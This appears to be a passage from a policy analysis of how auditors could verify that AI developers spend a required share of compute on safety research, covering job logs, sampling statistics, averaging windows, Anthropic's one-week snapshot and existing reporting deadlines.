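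An automatic bar does not stop a developer that reports a false share. The audit is then the first chance to find the breach, and the auditor needs records detailed enough to show it.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a system of records for this purpose, called verified compute allocation disclosures. According to Lifland, an auditor must establish that the compute they can see matches what the company claims, and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see.

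Dean and Larsen set out the method in four steps:

1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, type of chip and time window. For a research job, the log also names the owner, the code and the datasets, the AI agent that started the job, if any, and any other jobs it started in turn. For customer use, it records whether the exchanges feed into training.
2. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capability work. The company also estimates how much compute was idle.
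3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its method, estimates its error rate, lists any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and describes about 30 randomly drawn projects from outside capability research.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

For an averaging rule, the most important part of each log entry is its time window. It lets an auditor add up the same records over a day, a month or a year, and divide a job that runs past midnight on the last day of a quarter between the two quarters. If the company kept only fortnightly totals, the auditor could not test a calendar quarter exactly, because a quarter does not divide evenly into fortnights.

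It is easier to verify how much compute a developer uses than what the developer uses it for. Wheatley reports that Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process." Cloud providers can already see whether a job is training a model or running one, but Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Both involve training and running models.

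Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to get around it. They worry most about mislabeled capability work and work done on outside compute, and say both can happen without anyone lying. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a developer that reports a safety share of 25 percent might actually have a share of 19 percent. In their sample disclosure, research with little capability benefit uses only 4 percent of compute, so a 6 percent error could be larger than the entire category.

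They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and aren't very confident in any single detail. Technology can't fill the gaps yet either. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author isn't an expert in the field, reports that the tools that could verify AI workloads under an international treaty aren't ready to deploy. For now, an audit would depend on company logs and on people with access to them.

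### What a sample of 30 projects catches

The calculation for filler jobs also works for mislabeled ones. If a fraction *q* of the compute that a company places outside capability research is really capability work, then:

chance of drawing at least one mislabeled project = 1 − (1 − *q*)^30

This is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 percent, for *q* = 10 percent, but only 45 percent for *q* = 2 percent. The pool leaves out declared capability research, so 10 percent of the pool is a small part of the company's compute. If a developer reports a safety share of 25 percent and a tenth of the work it counts as safety is mislabeled, its true share is 22.5 percent.

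The formula also assumes that an auditor who reads the description of a mislabeled project will recognize that it is mislabeled. The third column of the table assumes the auditor does so only half the time. The last column covers five fortnightly reports in a row, or ten weeks, with a fresh sample each time and an auditor who always recognizes a mislabeled project.

| Compute in the pool that is mislabeled | One report | One report, auditor recognizes half | Five reports |
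|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 45% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 26% | 14% | 78% |

Frequent reports catch small, persistent mislabeling that a single sample would probably miss. An annual report with 30 projects gives the auditor one sample a year. That sample would need 149 projects to give the auditor a 95 percent chance of catching 2 percent mislabeling.

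A sample of 30 projects is more useful for detecting mislabeling than for measuring it. If 3 turn out to be capability work, the best estimate of the mislabeled share is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 27 percent. If none do, up to 9.5 percent of the pool could still be mislabeled at the same level of confidence. So if the claimed safety share is 25 percent, a clean sample only supports a share of at least about 22.6 percent. An auditor who finds even one mislabeled project should probably check many more before anyone calculates a deficit.

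### Short windows and noise

Labeling errors matter more in a short window. A few large jobs can make up most of a day's compute, so one wrong label can move that day's safety share by several percentage points. Over a longer period, independent errors partly cancel. If the error for one day has a standard deviation of *d*, the error for an average of *n* days has a standard deviation of *d*/√*n*.

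Suppose *d* is 5 percentage points. An auditor then has to decide how far below 25 percent an estimate can fall before it counts as a failure. The table sets each tolerance so that a developer that is always at exactly 25 percent has a 5 percent chance of failing at least one test over the whole year. If the developer had a 5 percent chance of failing each test, its chance of failing at least one of the year's 26 tests would be 74 percent.

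| Window | Standard deviation of the estimate | Tests a year | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.3 points | 26 | 3.9 points |
| 30 days | 0.9 points | 12 | 2.4 points |
| 90 days | 0.5 points | 4 | 1.2 points |
| 1 year | 0.3 points | 1 | 0.4 points |

The daily error of 5 points is a guess, since no developer has published its own figure. The tolerances are all proportional to it, so if the true error were 2.5 points, each tolerance would be half as large.

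A tolerance of 3.9 points barely weakens a test meant to stop bursts. A developer that drops to zero for two weeks fails by a wide margin, and one that drops to 20 percent fails about four times in five. But a developer could aim for 21.1 percent all year and do about a sixth less safety work than it owes. An auditor can prevent this by testing the same records twice, with a wide tolerance for each two-week period and a narrow one for the year.

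Averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same every day. Suppose the conversion between types of chip overstates the chips safety researchers use by 10 percent. A developer at 25 percent will then appear to be at 26.8 percent in a window of any length. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, which would let outsiders catch such errors.

### Anthropic's week in July

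Current practice is far from this. The only recent safety share from a frontier developer comes from the compute snapshot described earlier, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Safety research took about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20. The share was about 12 percent when the company counted only AI-led research, according to IT之家.

Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because they leave out work that advances both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. Dean and Larsen would also leave out work that advances both. The classifier compute could be large, since classifiers take as much compute as non-capability research in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure. A company that had to meet a legal minimum would have a reason to count both the dual-purpose work and the classifier compute.

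The figure gives a rough idea of how much of its research compute a frontier developer used for safety research in one week. It shows that a developer can sort this compute by purpose, and that the safety share was far below 25 percent that week. It can't show whether the week was typical, whether the share was rising or falling, or what the average for the year will be.

It was also nearly two months old when Anthropic published it on September 17. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If research compute grew at the same rate and safety researchers kept the same number of chips, their share would have fallen from 6 percent to 4.8 percent by the day of publication, and to about 3.6 percent by early December. Nothing suggests that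 Anthropic froze its safety compute, but the calculation shows how quickly a snapshot can go out of date.

Anthropic's financial statements cover longer periods. Gan reports that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. These figures don't separate out safety work, but they show that the split between customers and everything else can change a lot within a year. If the remaining 73 percent in the first half of 2026 were all research, 6 percent of research compute would be about 4.4 percent of the total.

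Outsiders can't yet check the July figure. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean developer forum, 박정환 (2026) writes that checking it would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions along with the numbers, and someone to rerun its classifier on a random part of the data. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That access would be enough for a proper audit if it includes the job logs.

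If a regulator has to rely on single weeks, it should pick them at random after they have ended. A developer that knew the week in advance could make its figures for that week look better than usual, as banks have done at the ends of quarters. Even random weeks miss a lot. In a year with one nine-week burst, one random week has a 17 percent chance of falling within the burst, and four have about a 53 percent chance of including at least one week from it. Since the developer has to log every job anyway, the regulator has little reason to check only some weeks.

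### Moving work across the edge of a window

Accurate records can still give a misleading picture if a developer shifts work to just outside the period that counts.

Training data is the simplest case, because a developer can prepare it months before using it. Suppose a training run takes 600,000 chip-hours and preparing its data takes 300,000. If both fall in the same window, the developer owes 300,000 chip-hours of safety work at a required share of 25 percent. If it prepares the data before the obligation takes effect, it owes only 200,000. Moving the preparation from one covered window to an earlier one gains the developer nothing overall, because it then owes more in the earlier window. The problem therefore arises mainly when a rule first takes effect, when the required share rises, or after a gap in enforcement. Dean and Larsen's logs would list the datasets behind each training run,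 so an auditor could count the chip-hours used to prepare old data in the window in which the developer uses it.

A developer can also save better algorithms for a later run. These are harder to trace because the chip-hours spent developing them appear in the right window and only the capability gain comes later. Lifland adds that others might steal the unused algorithms in the meantime, or the algorithms might spread in other ways. Limiting only training runs doesn't stop developers from building up unused algorithms, so Lifland wants auditors to also verify how much compute goes into algorithm research.

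A developer can also change how it uses a job's results after the window has closed. It might count a project as safety research in March and use the results to train a stronger model in June. Customer conversations raise a similar problem because the company may not decide to train on them until months after it used the compute. One solution is to keep the records open to correction for a year. The developer would label each job when it starts and could later change the label only to lower the job's safety share. If a correction reveals a shortfall in a closed window, the missing work would become a new deficit on the day of the correction.

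A rule needs a default for doubtful cases. Westover and Sheffield would count them as capability work, and would ignore activities that use very little compute, which would spare auditors many small disputes. They also point out that the simplest definition counts everything an AI company does as capability work. That is crude but possible for limits on capability research, which they were writing about. It can't work for a safety minimum, because every developer's safety share would be zero. A rule that requires safety work has to define it, even if the definition is difficult to apply.

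### Reporting deadlines that already exist

Existing rules set some short deadlines, but for reporting incidents and risk assessments rather than for safety effort. As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, asks for a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

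The incident deadlines start only when something goes wrong, so a developer could spend nine months on capability research without triggering them. The quarterly summaries come closer to what a safety effort obligation needs, but they describe risks and don't have to include a safety share. Dean and Larsen suggest the safety framework under SB 53 as a starting place for the disclosures, but developers have to review it only once a year, so fortnightly figures would need a separate schedule.

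The newest deadlines come from a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four commitments without deadlines in September 2026, and that the White House published the dates in early December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

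The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. In the delay calculation, the audit could therefore take any length of time, so even a two-week window would not guarantee a prompt finding. The companies could fix this themselves in the contracts they sign with their auditors this month, by giving the auditors access to the job logs from the first day and setting a deadline for each report.
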